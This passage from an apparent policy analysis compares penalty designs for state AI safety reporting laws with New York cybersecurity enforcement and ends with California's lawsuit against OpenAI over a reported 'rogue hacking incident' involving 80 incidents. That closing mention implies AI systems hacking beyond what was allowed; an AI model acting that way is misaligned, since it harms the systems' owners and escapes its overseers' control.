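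Heavy penalties for breaking a framework discourage ambitious promises, but this concern applies less to heavy penalties for hiding an incident or deliberately lying about a test, which encourage honesty. A legislature could keep the $1 million limit for framework breaches and set a much higher one for deliberate concealment. All three acts instead apply the same limits to both and leave the court to distinguish between them by severity.

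### Evidence from New York's cybersecurity rules

New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, has enforced similar reporting rules since 2017. Banks, insurers and other licensed companies must report certain cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours and file a yearly compliance statement.

Penalties in data breach cases have often been only a little above the AI acts' limits. Residential Mortgage Services agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2021 after examiners found that it had not reported a 2019 breach. In 2022, the cruise company Carnival agreed to pay $5 million, about 0.04% of its revenue that year, over several failures, including reporting a breach late. Hunton notes that Delta Dental more recently agreed to pay $2.25 million over its response to a data breach.

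In these cases, companies kept breaking the rules after the department had begun to penalise others. This does not show that the penalties failed, because nobody knows how many more companies would have stayed silent without them. The settlements covered poor security as well as poor reporting, so the size of the penalty for a missing report alone is unclear.

The comparison with AI is still useful because the department can influence these companies by means other than penalties. Its examiners can inspect company records, which is how they found the unreported breach at Residential Mortgage Services. It can also threaten a company's licence, and Carnival gave up its licences to sell insurance in New York as part of its settlement. The AI office has no express power to inspect developers routinely and cannot revoke a licence, so a penalty of the same size would probably deter an AI developer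 less.

Two other features of the cybersecurity rules could work for AI. A company's highest-ranking executive and its head of information security must sign the yearly statement, which makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know about a problem. The rules also treat a material failure to comply for any 24-hour period as a violation, so a company gains less by delaying a correction. None of the AI acts applies either rule to frameworks and transparency reports.

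California's privacy law limits penalties to a few thousand dollars per violation, but the total can be large when a company has many customers. Hunton lists a record settlement of $12.75 million with General Motors. That was less than 0.01% of the company's yearly revenue of more than $180 billion.

### Other ways to set a penalty

The table applies several penalty designs to a company whose transparency report stays incomplete for 40 days. The percentages and the daily amount are only examples.

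| Design | Company with $500 million | Company with $20 billion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current limit in California, counted as one violation | $1 million | $1 million | Too small to matter to the larger company |
| 0.1% of revenue | $500,000 | $20 million | Depends on whose revenue counts |
| 10% of the cost of a $139 million training run | $13.9 million | $13.9 million | Falls as computing becomes cheaper |
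| $100,000 a day | $4 million | $4 million | Does not suit a single false statement |

A revenue-based limit adjusts to the size of the company, but it can give odd results for conglomerates. If a lab earned only $10 million but belonged to a company with $400 billion in revenue, a limit of 0.1% would be $400 million. A legislature could count only revenue from AI, though companies would argue about which revenue qualified. One reason to count the parent's revenue is that the parent may be pressing the lab to release its models faster.

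Daily penalties suit documents that a company can still publish or correct. At $100,000 a day, a company would save $3 million by fixing its report after ten days instead of 40. The $1,000 daily penalty for a missing disclosure statement is too small to give a company of this size much reason to hurry. A larger single penalty makes more sense for a false statement or a skipped test, where the harm may already be done.

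California recently took another approach with social media, tying the penalty to the damage. Under Assembly Bill 2, signed in September 2026, a company that negligently harms children through its platform faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per child, Mondaq reports, so the limit for harming 300 children would be $300 million. This approach would rarely help to enforce a reporting duty, because most reporting failures have no identifiable victim.

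A court could also make a company give up what it gained, which in the example of the shortened test would be $4.2 million. That would not deter a calculating company that expected to be caught only one time in ten, because it would keep the gain the other nine times. The court would have to take ten times the gain, or $42 million, to remove the incentive.

A court order can work better because it deals with the violation directly. If the court made the company withdraw the model until it had finished the remaining 19 days of testing, the company would lose about as much time on the market as it had gained, and the public would get the promised test. Ignoring the order could lead to much heavier sanctions. But a judge may not know whether a test is adequate, and a mistaken order could keep a safe and useful model off the market.

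California is relying on such orders in its case against OpenAI. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that the state seeks $2,500 per violation, monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. The Associated Press reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it challenges.

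OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If the state wins the changes it wants, they could cost OpenAI far more than any penalty under SB 53, because they would affect how it tests every later model.
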